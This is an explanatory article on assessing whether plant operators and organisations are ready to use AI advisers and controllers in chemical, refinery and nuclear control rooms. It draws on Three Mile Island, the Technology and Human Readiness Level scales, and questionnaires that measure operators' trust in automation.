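# Assessing operator readiness to use AI tools in safety-critical process plants

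## What has to be ready before an operator uses an AI tool?

Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear power stations are process plants. They turn raw material into products, or heat into electricity, by keeping temperatures, pressures, flows and levels within limits. Operators monitor and control the process, usually from a control room. A mistake can release toxic gas, start a fire or damage a reactor core, so plants also have automatic controls, alarms and shutdown systems.

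Companies are now adding AI tools to this equipment, meaning software that uses machine learning or a language model to inform, advise or act for plant staff. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that a reinforcement-learning controller, which learns by trial and reward, had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for almost a year and would stay in service. Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a platform whose AI agents act on the operator's behalf when the process behaves abnormally, and demonstrated it at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. Honeywell reports that in several pilots the software made predictions an average of five to ten minutes before alarms. Both accounts come from the sellers, and Honeywell gives no rate of false warnings and no measure of what operators did with the true ones.

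Before an operator can use an AI tool safely, the technology has to work, its design has to suit its users, and those users and their organisation have to be able to work with it, including when it is wrong, so accuracy alone is not enough. People often use the word "readiness" for all three requirements without distinguishing them. An ordinary alarm shows where each matters.

### One alarm, from sensor to shutdown

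In a tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, a sensor measures the level, and a controller compares it with a target and moves a valve to bring the level to that target. The usual algorithm, PID, uses the current error (the difference between the level and the target), the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. While the controller works, the operator only has to watch the process.

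Suppose the outlet valve jams and the level climbs. When the level reaches a limit that engineers chose in advance, the alarm system sounds a tone and puts a message on the operator's display. The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 2* (2011) defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator's attention and response. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds that every alarm should have a defined response and should come early enough for the operator to carry it out. The operator reads the message, works out the cause and acts, perhaps by closing the inlet valve from the console or by sending a colleague to free the outlet valve by hand.

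The operator's available time is the gap between the alarm limit and the danger limit, divided by the speed of the rise. If the alarm comes at 80% full, the danger limit is 90% and the level rises by one percentage point a minute, the operator has ten minutes to notice, diagnose and act. A correct warning five to ten minutes before the alarm would extend that to 15 to 20 minutes. A wrong diagnosis that took six minutes to disprove would leave four of the original ten minutes.

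If the operator does not act in time, a separate protection system automatically closes the inlet or stops the pump, which engineers call a trip. According to HSE's *Control systems*, the protection system needs to be independent enough of the ordinary controls that a shared fault, such as a lost power supply or a common software error, does not disable both. Designers usually achieve this by physically separating the two systems and using different technology in each.

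HSE also notes that analysts typically assume an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a failure rate of one in a hundred may be achievable. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* describes an alarm function as a sensor, an alarm display, the operator's response, and the valve or switch that puts the response into effect. Where a plant relies on that chain to cut the risk of a major accident by more than a factor of ten, HSE classes the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system. An AI tool that changes how operators respond to such an alarm therefore alters a safety system, even if the tool isn't connected to any valve.

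### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, shows how a display can cause the rest of the chain to fail. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the sequence of events. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed as the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam.

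A control room light seemed to show that the valve had closed, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. Emergency cooling pumps started automatically. The crew's instruments showed a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure, but none measured the level around the core. The crew feared that the system would fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage despite the stuck-open valve if the crew had left the pumps alone.

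The light and the pumps both worked as designed. The crew lacked situation awareness, the knowledge of what the plant is doing, what that means and what will happen next. The flood of alarms also added to their workload, the mental demand that a task places on the person doing it. The display was one cause, and the Commission also found deficient training and inadequate procedures. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) is a professional body for specialists in designing equipment around people. Its *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026) lists both inadequate training and poor attention to the display of information as direct causes of the crew's failure to detect the loss of coolant.

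Operators depend more on displays as automation increases. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026), NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green expect operators of new reactors to perform few manual actions and to have few cues such as vibration or sound. They also expect long periods of low engagement, with sudden peaks in mental demand when something goes wrong.

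### Where AI can sit

How much harm a misleading AI tool can do depends on its place in the plant. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) classifies the possible places in nuclear plants, and the classification also fits other process plants. Andreas Bye works at the Norwegian institute IFE on the Halden project, an international research programme on people, technology and organisation. The classification starts from the control loop, which consists of the functions that directly change the state of the plant in real time, including those performed by operators.

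| Place of the AI | Who uses it | Time to catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| Confined controller, for example of one tank level | The operator, as supervisor | Until the process reaches a trip limit, less the time it takes to notice |
| Safety system | Nobody at the moment of a trip; engineers test it beforehand | None once it has to act |
| Adviser to the operator | The operator | Whatever the alarm leaves for a response |
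| Automation that bypasses the control room | The operator, who can interrupt it | Short, because the action comes before any human check |
| Offline use, such as maintenance or document search | Maintenance and engineering staff | Usually enough for analysis before anyone changes the plant |

Bye distinguishes only between online and offline use. Finer differences in time depend on how fast the process moves and where its limits are, as with the tank.

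Bye's example of a confined controller is a machine-learning agent that controlled a tank level in the chemical industry where a PID controller could not. The agent is confined because its inputs and outputs are limited, so engineers can test it for exactly the use they intend. If it fails anyway, a separate safety system limits the consequences. Yokogawa's distillation controller is a working case of AI at this level, and the company reports in *"A world's first" is now routine* that it remains in use on a unit that had been difficult to automate. Bye leaves open which criteria prove that a system is confined, since hidden links to other equipment could invalidate the argument that it is. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine government agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA),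 urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

Bye sees the least room for AI in the safety system. Its designers rely on diverse equipment, analog backup and formal methods (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification), and the nuclear industry has been sceptical of even ordinary digital electronics in safety systems. One proposal would run AI alongside a traditional system and base the whole safety claim on the traditional one. CISA and its partners say that language models, which can fabricate plausible but false answers, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant.

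An adviser, or decision support system, leaves the decision and the action to the operator. It might filter a flood of alarms, suggest why the level is rising or guide the crew through a procedure. Bye asks whether a language model in this role would always have to be right or could offer hypotheses for the crew to explore. The choice affects the design, because an operator can test a short list of possible causes against the instruments but has less reason to look further when given a single confident diagnosis.

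Automation that bypasses the control room acts first, though the operator can still step in. Honeywell's agents, which the company describes as "actively managing process abnormalities", come close to this. The level of automation matters most here, meaning how much of the task the machine does and whether it needs consent before it acts. Bye would judge such systems by their worst-case consequences. A nuclear battery in a satellite or a plant on the moon might run this way, but an ordinary industrial plant will probably still need human oversight. Bye doubts that oversight means much if the overseer cannot understand what the machine is doing.

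Offline tools face lighter regulation, and their users have time to check the output, but these tools can still cause accidents. If a maintenance tool misses a defect, it may go unnoticed until the plant needs the part. A plant could also start using an offline tool live. Language models already search event reports for engineers, and a plant could connect the same search to the control room to give live advice. Bye would then hold the tool to the standards for an adviser inside the loop, because its user and the time available would both have changed.

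This reasoning starts with how the tool is used, and Bye argues that safety requirements should be the same whether or not a system contains AI. But the type of AI affects whether a developer can meet them. Engineers can, to a certain extent, validate that a machine-learning model gives the same output for the same input, but they have less assurance with language models. Bye notes that an AI developer may be satisfied with answers that are correct 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million.

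### Trust and trustworthiness

Engineers who call an AI tool trusted usually mean that its answers are good. Bye proposes calling this property trustworthiness, meaning how much an operator should rely on the tool. Trust is the operator's attitude, meaning how much they are willing to rely on it. An operator may trust a tool that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right. In both cases trust is miscalibrated, and Morrow and Hughes Green warn that either too much or too little trust can lead to errors or unnecessary interventions.

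An operator with calibrated trust relies on a tool only as far as it is trustworthy, accepting its right advice and rejecting its wrong advice. To tell the two apart, the operator needs some evidence other than the tool's general record. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 diagnoses and 940 are right. An operator who accepts all of them acts on 60 wrong ones. An operator who accepts 94% of them to match the tool's record, but cannot tell right from wrong, still acts on about 56 wrong diagnoses and rejects about 56 right ones.

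Developers and operators therefore need different information. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) screened 236 articles and examined 48 closely for *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, a literature review for the German Aerospace Center. They found that developers need to know about a model's internal operations, while end users need to know about its results or behaviour. The review mainly concerned air traffic control, so the finding carries over to process plants by analogy, though operators in both settings supervise largely automatic systems. The researchers also found that information about a tool's limitations and possible failures can increase trust and acceptance, but they found inconclusive evidence on whether explanations in general do so.

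An explanation should not raise an operator's trust in wrong advice. It is more useful when it gives the operator something to check. Bye expects little from explaining an AI model's inner workings to its user, but thinks that a tool might give the reasons for its conclusion. In the tank example, it could report that the outlet flow has dropped to zero although the valve has received a command to open. The operator can check that against the flow meter in seconds. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to make such checks with alternative sensors and their own senses.

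### Three kinds of readiness

Suppose three plants install the same adviser for the tank, a tool that names the cause of a rising level and recommends a response. Each plant lacks one thing that has to be ready before an operator uses the tool.

At one plant the display is clear and the crew know the tool well, but the technology is not ready because the engineers trained the model on data from before a change of raw material. CISA's guidance lists this kind of decay as model drift. When the outlet valve jams, the tool wrongly reports a fault at the inlet. The crew check the flow meter, reject the advice and free the valve. They are safe, but they would have been quicker without the tool.

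At another plant, the model is right and the crew know how to use it, but its advice appears without reasons on a secondary screen, beneath dozens of routine messages. The operator finds it after the trip has shut the process down. The design for human use was not ready, and a more accurate model would not have helped.

At the last plant, the diagnosis is right and the display shows it to the operator with its evidence, but the people and the organisation are not ready. The vendor trained only the day shift, and the alarm comes at night. No procedure covers whether an operator may act on the tool's advice without asking a supervisor, and the supervisor is out in the plant. By the time they have spoken, the process has tripped.

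The last failure is the easiest to miss because no test of the product would reveal it. According to Morrow and Hughes Green, lean staffing, training led by developers or vendors, and responsibilities shared between vendors and plant owners make it more likely at new reactors. This kind of readiness can also fade. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

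Each kind of readiness also needs its own evidence. Tests against plant data can show whether a model finds the right cause. Simulator trials with representative operators can show whether they notice the advice and understand it. Operator readiness is the demonstrated ability of the people who will use a tool to work with it safely. Assessing it requires observing those people in scenarios that include wrong advice. Assessors can rate the technology on the nine-step Technology Readiness Level scale and the system's design on the nine-step Human Readiness Level scale, which the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society recommends for future nuclear plants. Despite its name, the Human Readiness Level does not rate the individual people who operate the system.

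## How do readiness scales rate technology and people together?

NASA devised the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) in the 1970s to track a technology from an observed principle at level 1 to a system proven in real missions at level 9. Government agencies and companies now use the scale when deciding what to fund or buy. It measures the equipment's maturity, but a prototype can reach TRL 7 in a plant while its makers still know little about how operators will use it.

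HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021) adds a nine-level scale that rates how ready a technology is for human use. Its Human Readiness Levels (HRLs) match the TRLs one to one, so that work on displays, tasks and training keeps pace with work on the equipment. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved it as ANSI/HFES 400-2021 in September 2021, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022), which employs one of the standard's writers. HFES had issued a draft for public comment that January and later changed the wording of levels 6 and 8.

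### The nine levels side by side

HFES groups levels 1 to 3 as basic research and development, levels 4 to 6 as technology demonstrations, and levels 7 to 9 as full-scale testing, production and deployment.

| Level | Technology (TRL) | Design for human use (HRL) | Evidence for the HRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Basic facts about human abilities and limits that bear on the idea | Likely users, first usage scenarios, possible risks |
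| 2 | A concept or application | Concepts and guidelines for human use | Tasks for each role, errors with comparable systems, first measures of performance |
| 3 | Proof of concept for critical functions | Requirements for human performance | Analyses of tasks, decisions, safety, staffing and training |
| 4 | Components that work in a laboratory | Comparison of design options through models and tests of single tasks | Test report on mock-ups, covering for example workload, timing and errors |
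| 5 | Components that work in a relevant environment | Evaluation of prototypes in simulations of part of the job | Test report with users from outside the design team |
| 6 | Prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | Mature design, demonstrated in a high-fidelity simulator or the real setting | Objective measures across normal, abnormal and emergency scenarios |
| 7 | Prototype demonstration in the operational environment | Verification of the design there, with the final development system | Proof that the design meets its requirements and that procedures and training work |
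| 8 | Complete and qualified system | Approval of the design in real operations, with the production system | Repeat of the full tests, with remaining problems resolved |
| 9 | System proven in operation | Successful use under systematic monitoring | Records of errors, accidents and training results |

HFES leaves the rating to human systems experts, who have training or experience in human factors or a related field such as safety or psychology. A project must have engaged and funded them by HRL 3. From HRL 4, they write a test plan and a test report at each level. They choose which of the standard's questions apply to the project and treat a level as complete once they can answer those questions positively. For an adviser that diagnoses alarms, the work at HRL 2 might include interviewing operators about the existing alarms, searching incident reports for past misdiagnoses and listing ways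 people could misuse the advice.

Test participants must resemble the eventual operators more closely as the levels rise. In a proposed amendment, HFES (2023) accepted students, design team members and retired operators in early tests, but ruled out such convenience samples from HRL 5 upwards. By HRL 6, the participants must cover the full range of relevant user characteristics, and at HRL 9 the operators themselves use the system at work.

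The US Defense Department has adopted the standard. Judi See, who led the writing committee, predicted that contractors would adopt it too because the scale would appear in their contracts, according to Marjorie Censer, editor-in-chief of the magazine *Aerospace America*. See also named the Army as an early user and said that the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA were studying how the scale might fit their processes.

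### One name for a design and for a crew

HFES defines human readiness as the readiness of a technology for its intended users in the place where they will use it. The standard does not cover those users' current physical or mental readiness. The experts do check at HRL 7 whether the near-final training material works, but an adviser would keep its HRL 9 even if a plant gave it to an untrained crew, like the night shift in the tank example.

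*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes a framework for military AI that also uses the term "Human Readiness Level", but for the preparedness of operators, commanders and support staff. An assessor would check whether users have learned to interpret the AI's recommendations, understand how it fails and have the authority to shut it down. The evidence could come from training records, field exercises or a simulator test that each operator must pass. This preparedness is close to operator readiness, and an HRL 8 under the HFES standard would not establish it.

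The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical requirements for ships and offshore units, mixes the two meanings in *Beyond Technology Readiness* (2026). The paper presents the HFES levels as a measure of how prepared a technology is for human use. It also says that the shipping industry lacks an HRL framework to evaluate "operator preparedness", and it lists staffing models and watch policies among the things to assess. The company that runs the ship sets these, so a vendor cannot settle them in advance for every customer. A buyer who receives an HRL from a vendor therefore needs to know which definition the vendor used. An approach from the nuclear industry avoids the ambiguity by naming human, technical and organisational readiness separately.

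### A technical and a social test at every level

AI systems are harder to rate because a model's behaviour depends on its data and can change after each round of training. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) therefore gives every HRL two exit criteria, a technical one for the data or the model and a social one for the people who will use it. A project must meet both before it moves up, so good model performance cannot compensate for missing work with users.

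The example is a model that ranks maintenance jobs at a site with many failure records. Engineers, technicians and managers there set priorities differently because their experience differs. The model is meant to make the ranking less subjective and to save time.

The research phase begins at HRL 1, where the developers identify the records and failure descriptions that the model will need. They also study what tasks the staff do and how well the staff can interpret records and handle AI tools. At HRL 2 they label and clean the maintenance logs, and choose design guidelines for the screen that will present the results. At HRL 3 they select candidate models and plan experiments to compare them. On the social side, they specify how staff will hear about urgent jobs, for example through alerts.

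Each level of the demonstration phase combines work on the model with a trial by staff. At HRL 4, the developers train the model to a performance target they set beforehand, and staff use its scores to rank jobs in a simulated exercise. At HRL 5, the developers compare the model's output with expert judgements on a subset of the records, and staff repeat the exercise on a more realistic prototype. At HRL 6, the developers connect the model to the work order system and verify that its scores change the priorities correctly. Staff then use the connected system in scenarios ranging from routine maintenance to emergencies.

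From HRL 7 on, the model works on live records. The developers measure its precision (the share of jobs it marks as urgent that are urgent) and recall (the share of urgent jobs that it marks). Maintenance staff use it in their normal setting. At HRL 8, the developers add automatic alerts for declining performance and a procedure for retraining, and staff test the system across the full range of operations. At HRL 9, auditors look for bias in the rankings and review privacy, fairness and transparency.

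Yalim and Handley offer this as an illustration, and they report no test results and set no pass marks. The technical test at HRL 5 also fits poorly with the tool's purpose, because if expert rankings are too subjective, a model could pass by reproducing the experts' habits. Comparing the model's rankings with the equipment that later failed would be a stronger check.

Yalim and Handley acknowledge that urgency and the consequences of error may require substantial changes to the criteria in other fields. For an alarm adviser, the social criterion at HRL 6 would have to include whether operators can reject a wrong diagnosis in the few minutes available.

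### Oil, gas and shipping

The oil and gas industry already rates the technical maturity of its equipment. The American Petroleum Institute's API 17N introduced technology readiness levels (TRLs) to the industry to guide decisions about new technology in complex systems. The industry has no comparable history of rating human readiness. Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, looked at offshore control centres and shipping and, according to the abstract, found no earlier description of a human readiness level (HRL) case in either industry.

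One retrospective assessment examined an autonomous ferry and its shore control room. The ferry had reached technology readiness level (TRL) 4 to 5, but the project only partly met human readiness levels (HRL) 1 and 2. The team had done a good deal of human-centred design but had not documented it systematically or arranged it by level. A low HRL can therefore mean that nobody did the work or that nobody recorded it, and missing records are much easier to fix.

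Johnsen and Aminoff used existing material to complete the two levels. For HRL 1, they described how the job changes when an operator supervises a ferry remotely. For HRL 2, they wrote guidelines for alarms and the information the operator needs, listed possible errors, and chose initial measures, including situation awareness, workload and reliance on the automation. They consider the scale useful for technology-focused teams with little human factors expertise. That judgement is based on one project at the earliest levels, before the assessment had produced any data on operators' performance.

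For oil and gas, Johnsen and Aminoff fit the human readiness levels (HRLs) to two methods that Norwegian control room engineers already use. ISO 11064 is an international standard for designing control centres, and CRIOP combines checklists with team discussions of critical scenarios. Johnsen and Aminoff place HRL 1 to 3 in the ISO standard's clarification phase, HRL 4 in analysis, HRL 5 in conceptual design, HRL 6 to 8 in detailed design and construction, and HRL 9 in operation. A project team could then draw its HRL evidence from documents it has to produce anyway, such as task analyses and user test reports. The same mapping should suit a refinery or chemical plant, since ISO 11064 covers control centres in general.

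ABS proposes to add HRL milestones to its existing process for qualifying new technology, and to require a package of human factors evidence at each approval. The measurements it suggests become more demanding at higher levels, from a basic task analysis at HRL 1 to error rates, timing and situation awareness in a simulator at HRL 6. ABS has not settled who should be responsible for HRL work at each stage.

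ABS supports its case with the example of the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, which lost power in a storm in 2019 with 1,374 people on board and drifted close to the shore. The generators had too little oil, and the crew then got more alarms than they could handle. ABS blames declining training and small changes to the system over the years. A good rating at delivery would not have prevented that kind of decline, so the monitoring at HRL 9 has to continue as long as the system is in use.

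### What a single number hides

The ferry project's rating for human use was much lower than its rating for technology. A manager who has to approve or reject a product may want to merge the two ratings into one, but the result depends heavily on how they are merged.

Suppose a vendor has built an adviser that diagnoses alarms. The prototype has run on live data at a plant, with its output hidden from the crew, and it usually identifies the right cause. That puts its technology readiness at TRL 7. The vendor has also modelled the operator's workload and tested pictures of the display with its own engineers, which puts its human readiness at HRL 4. No independent operator has used the adviser in a realistic task.

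The average of the two ratings is (7 + 4) / 2 = 5.5, which suggests a product somewhat past the middle of its development. The minimum, 4, shows how far the weaker side has come, which matters more here because accurate diagnoses do not help an operator who misreads the display.

HFES does not merge the ratings at all. In its 2021 draft it plots them against each other on a chart of programme risk, meaning the risk to the project's completion and to the system's users. Four imaginary products show how much each method conceals:

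| TRL | HRL | Average | Minimum | Risk on the HFES chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | Low |
| 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | Medium |
| 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | Very high |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Low |

A product with an average of 5.5 can carry anything from low to very high risk. The minimum shows the adviser's lower rating, but it is also 4 for a product at level 4 on both scales, which carries little risk because its designers can still change it. The plant therefore needs to see both ratings. The chart is rough, and the product at TRL 6 and HRL 5 is medium risk there but high risk in the draft's text. The adviser is very high risk in both.

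Developers normally freeze the engineering design at about TRL 7. If operators then struggle with the display, the vendor has to reopen finished work or leave the problem to training and procedures. HFES cites estimates that a change costs up to 60 to 100 times more once the design is final. Those estimates date from the 1990s, and a software display may be cheaper to change than hardware, but the vendor would still have to repeat its tests.

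To close the gap, the vendor would have to do the work it skipped:

- **For HRL 5**, operators who had no part in the design use a working prototype for part of the job, such as reading an alarm and its diagnosis and choosing a response. The vendor corrects the display where they go wrong.
- **For HRL 6**, representative crews handle complete scenarios in a high-fidelity simulator, including emergencies. The assessors record errors and time to diagnosis. Some scenarios should contain wrong advice and others no advice, because the crew will meet both in the plant.
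- **For HRL 7**, the final version goes into the control room with its procedures and training, and the experts verify that it meets the requirements under real noise, lighting and stress. A plant cannot stage a dangerous upset for this purpose, so evidence on emergencies would still have to come largely from the simulator.

The vendor could have done much of this earlier. HFES notes that software developers can use prototypes to reach HRL 4 or 5 while the software is still at TRL 2 or 3. An engineer could have typed in diagnoses while operators worked with the display, long before the model was accurate enough to supply the diagnoses.

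### The minimum rule in AI scales

Researchers have also built readiness scales specifically for AI, and several contain a minimum rule. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, combine three earlier frameworks into a nine-level AI Readiness Level. An assessor first assigns a level ℓ according to where the system has worked, from a laboratory benchmark up to sustained operation. Six further checks can then lower the result. They cover the specification of the task, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge and the choice and tuning of the algorithm. The final level is

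min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ)

where each c is 9 if the assessor finds no gap, and 6 or 4 if there is a gap, depending on how serious it is. The term ρ is 7 for a system in a regulated field that has no stated certification, and 9 otherwise. An alarm adviser that has run on live plant data starts at ℓ = 7. If its makers admit that nobody has established the right to use the training data, the relevant c is 4 and the adviser falls to 4.

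None of the six checks concerns the operator, so the minimum does not include human readiness, and the adviser at TRL 7 and HRL 4 would keep a 7 on this scale if its data were in order. The scale also does not lower a rating when a vendor leaves out information, such as data quality. That suits its purpose of rating projects from written descriptions, but a plant deciding whether to rely on a tool needs to count missing evidence against the tool.

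Vasquez and colleagues tested the scale by having language models rate ten graduate theses. A single model using an earlier AI version of the TRL gave an average rating of 6.2, while a panel of models using the new scale and its minimum rule gave 4.5. For a thesis on detecting tomatoes, the model assigned to data quality found an admission that the validation data were unbalanced, and the rule lowered the rating from 5 to 4. The researchers had no expert ratings for comparison, so the test shows that the new method is stricter but not whether it is more accurate.

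Browne and Bailey include human readiness as one of the five gates in their framework. The others are alignment with the commander's intent, justified confidence from testing, governance and data readiness. A system must reach an acceptable standard at each gate, and a surplus at one cannot offset a shortfall at another. Commanders may still deploy a system that only partly passes if they know about the shortfall and plan for it. Vasquez and colleagues report that, in case studies of an earlier version of this framework, some commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored as low as 1 for AI readiness.

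### Technical maturity in research up to 2023

The TRL alone can show how mature AI systems tested with users were. In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) searched four databases and found 640 articles. They kept the 24 that described a concrete AI system in a safety-critical industry and involved its users. None of these articles stated a TRL, so the reviewers assigned one to each, choosing the lower level whenever two seemed to fit.

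They placed four systems at TRL 8, three at TRL 6, one at TRL 5, eleven at TRL 4 and five at TRL 3. None was at TRL 7 or TRL 9. The systems at TRL 3 and 4, two thirds of the total, had not gone beyond the laboratory. The four TRL 8 ratings may be too high, since those systems include the social robot Pepper and a chatbot listed as Telegram. Vasquez and colleagues would not rate a new application as mature just because it uses a mature ready-made product.

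These ratings describe published research with users up to 2023, and 17 of the 24 articles concerned healthcare. They are a poor guide to what process plants had installed, because the review would include a product like Yokogawa's controller only if somebody had published a study of its users. Researchers had involved users while most of the reviewed systems were still at an early stage, which is an encouraging sign for human readiness.

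### Objections to the scales

Readiness levels are ordinal: they have an order but no fixed distance between them, like finishing places in a race. Nobody has shown that the step from HRL 4 to 5 equals the step from 7 to 8, so an average of 5.5 has no defined meaning. Taking the minimum avoids averaging but still assumes that a 4 on one scale is comparable with a 4 on the other. The only basis for that assumption is HFES's one-to-one matching. *Setting standards*, from Sandia National Laboratories, where See works, presents the HRL as a single number that people in any industry will understand. The number is easier to defend as a label for a body of evidence, so a plant that receives "HRL 4" should also receive the list of criteria that the product has not yet met.

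The ratings also depend on judgement. HFES lets qualified experts tailor the criteria and decide whether a project has satisfied them. Yalim and Handley concede that qualities such as appropriate interpretability or calibrated trust have no standard measures, which makes ratings hard to compare between organisations. Technical ratings have a similar weakness, and Vasquez and colleagues describe expert panels for TRLs as prone to inconsistency. As simple safeguards, assessors can work independently before they compare results, and can take the lower level when in doubt, as Bach and colleagues did. Browne and Bailey suggest replacing interviews about comfort with simulator tests in which operators must respond correctly. These steps still involve judgement, but they let another assessor see where it was used.

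A related complaint is that the standard specifies what to establish but not how. HFES left this open deliberately, relying on the methods an organisation already has. Handley (2025), in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, notes that many organisations have no formal process for this, and maps each level to activities that could produce the data. ISO 11064 and CRIOP can serve the same purpose for a control room, and nuclear researchers have evaluation grids called GONUKE and GAINE. But ABS notes that no unified method yet exists for measuring HRLs. Two vendors who both report HRL 6 may have run very different tests, so a buyer has to read the test reports.

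The evidence that the scales improve safety is also thin. Sylvain Bruni of Aptima told the conference that Censer covered, "if your human readiness lags technology readiness, you are going to fail". Yalim and Handley are more cautious, writing that support for the framework still rests on case studies and theory, and that researchers have yet to measure its effect on error rates, costs or trust. There are strong general engineering reasons to find display problems before the design is final, but they do not show that assigning HRLs finds more of those problems than a competent human factors programme would without them.

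Retraining creates the most awkward problem for AI, because the evidence for a model's readiness level can stop applying as soon as the model is retrained. Suppose the alarm adviser reaches HRL 7 and the vendor then retrains it on data from a new raw material. Its overall accuracy rises, but it now makes mistakes on pump faults, which it used to diagnose well. The display is the same, and operators have learned to rely on the adviser for those faults.

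Yalim and Handley would repeat the HRL checks after every significant update and record usability, explainability and trust for each version. They admit that deciding which updates are significant takes judgement, especially for a model that learns continuously. Vasquez and colleagues rate a reworked system at the current level of the reworked part, however long the rest has been in service. A plant could apply both ideas to the retrained adviser by withdrawing its HRL 7 rating until crews have repeated the simulator scenarios, including the new pump errors. If the vendor had also changed how the advice appears on the screen, the work would have to restart at HRL 5.

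## How are an operator's trust, comfort and workload measured?

A crew can bring a simulated plant to a safe state even if one operator ignores the AI adviser and another follows it without checking. Assessors therefore need evidence about the operators' opinions and workload, and a record of the advice they accepted and rejected.

Operators' opinions are a poor substitute for that record. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation and found that the correlation between people's trust in a system and their actual dependence on it was quite low on average. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a case-by-case decision. People may also have to rely on a system they do not trust much. For example, an operator with four minutes left before a trip might accept a doubtful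 diagnosis because there is no time to test it.

### Trust before and after using a tool

Operators trust or distrust a new tool to some degree before they use it. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed 101 papers and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as task difficulty, workload and the person's self-confidence. Learned trust is trust in a particular system. It starts from the system's reputation and what the person already knows about it, then changes as the person experiences its reliability and errors.

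Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, applied these ideas to language models in nuclear plants. The team came from Old Dominion University and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research. They sorted 41 relevant papers by the factor each discussed as an influence on trust: 21 covered the system's trustworthiness, nine its performance, six the perceived risk and five the operator's skill. These counts reflect how often researchers have studied each factor and are weak evidence of how strongly it affects trust.

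In a meta-analysis that Yamani and colleagues cite, the performance and reliability of an AI system predicted people's trust in it, as did their understanding of AI and their expertise in the task, but their age did not. People relied on automation more when the stakes were high in some experiments, but trusted and used it less in others. Yamani and colleagues found no research on how the particular risks of running a nuclear plant affect trust in language models.

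To separate the trust an operator brings from the trust they learn by using the tool, assessors give general questionnaires before the operator sees the tool and specific ones after each session with it. If an operator scored high beforehand, a high score afterwards is weak evidence about the tool.

In the Perfect Automation Schema questionnaire, people rate eight statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Assessors separately score two subscales, one for high expectations of automation and one for the all-or-none belief that automation either works or does not. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, used the questionnaire in simulator research for the NRC. They gave it to participants before the session, together with ten statements about intention to trust automation.

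Watkins and colleagues chose the schema because they expect automation in nuclear plants to be highly reliable. A person with a high score may then assume that the automation is perfect and stop checking it. The all-or-none belief could also lead an operator to give up on a useful tool after its first mistake. The questionnaire cannot show which an operator will do, because it has no questions about a particular tool or error. It is more useful for deciding who needs extra practice with a tool that is sometimes wrong.

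### Questionnaires about a particular tool

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. Watkins and colleagues call it the Checklist of Trust between People and Automation. Other researchers call it the Trust in Automation Scale, which can be confused with a later questionnaire of almost the same name.

After using a system, people rate the Checklist's 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements, such as "I am wary of the system", express distrust. The other seven, such as "The system is dependable", express trust or familiarity. To get a single score, an assessor subtracts each distrust rating from 8, then averages all 12 numbers.

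An operator who gives every statement a 6 scores (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.3. A colleague who has no opinion and answers 4 throughout scores 4.0. The two scores are close, but the first operator finds the tool dependable and is also wary of it, which may be the attitude a plant wants.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) found that the single score is also statistically weak. In an online experiment, 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and then filled in the Checklist. A model with one underlying attitude fitted their answers poorly, and the fit became acceptable only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate attitudes. An assessor should therefore report separate averages for trust and distrust, which would both be 6 for the first operator.

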